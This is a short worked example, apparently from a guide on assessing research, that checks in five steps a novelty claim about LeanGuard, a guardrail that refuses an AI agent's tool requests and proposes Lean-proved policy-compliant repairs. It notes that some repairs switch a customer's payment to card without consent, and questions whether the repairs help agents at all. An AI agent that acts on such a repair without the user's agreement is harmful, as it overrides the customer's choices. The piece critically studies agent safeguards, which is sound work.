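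### Checking a claim of novelty

LeanGuard's claim about proved repairs is specific enough to check in five steps.

1. Restate the claim without its special terms. After refusing an agent's request, software looks for a similar request that the rules permit and proves that they permit it.

2. Search for each part under older names. Reference monitors refuse requests, and shields can replace a forbidden action with a safe one. Database researchers have used "repair" for a minimal change that makes data satisfy its constraints since at least a 1999 paper by Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki. Among guardrails for language-model agents, Sankar and colleagues cite ToolSafe, which gives the agent feedback on its tool calls, and the Lean-Agent Protocol, which checks financial actions against rules written in Lean.

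3. Identify what remains. Here it is a machine-checked proof for a corrected version of the agent's own request. The parts are old, but none of the earlier systems that Sankar and colleagues discuss combines them in this way.

4. Find the test of that part. The search found proved repairs for 88 refusals. In 18 of them, the repair paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The proof shows that the policy allows the new request, but not that the customer would agree to pay by card.

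5. Compare the conclusion with the test. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired request itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right correction may simply be doing better overall. The results support the claim that software can find proved repairs. A claim that the repairs help agents complete tasks would need a test in live conversations, some with the suggested repairs and some without.
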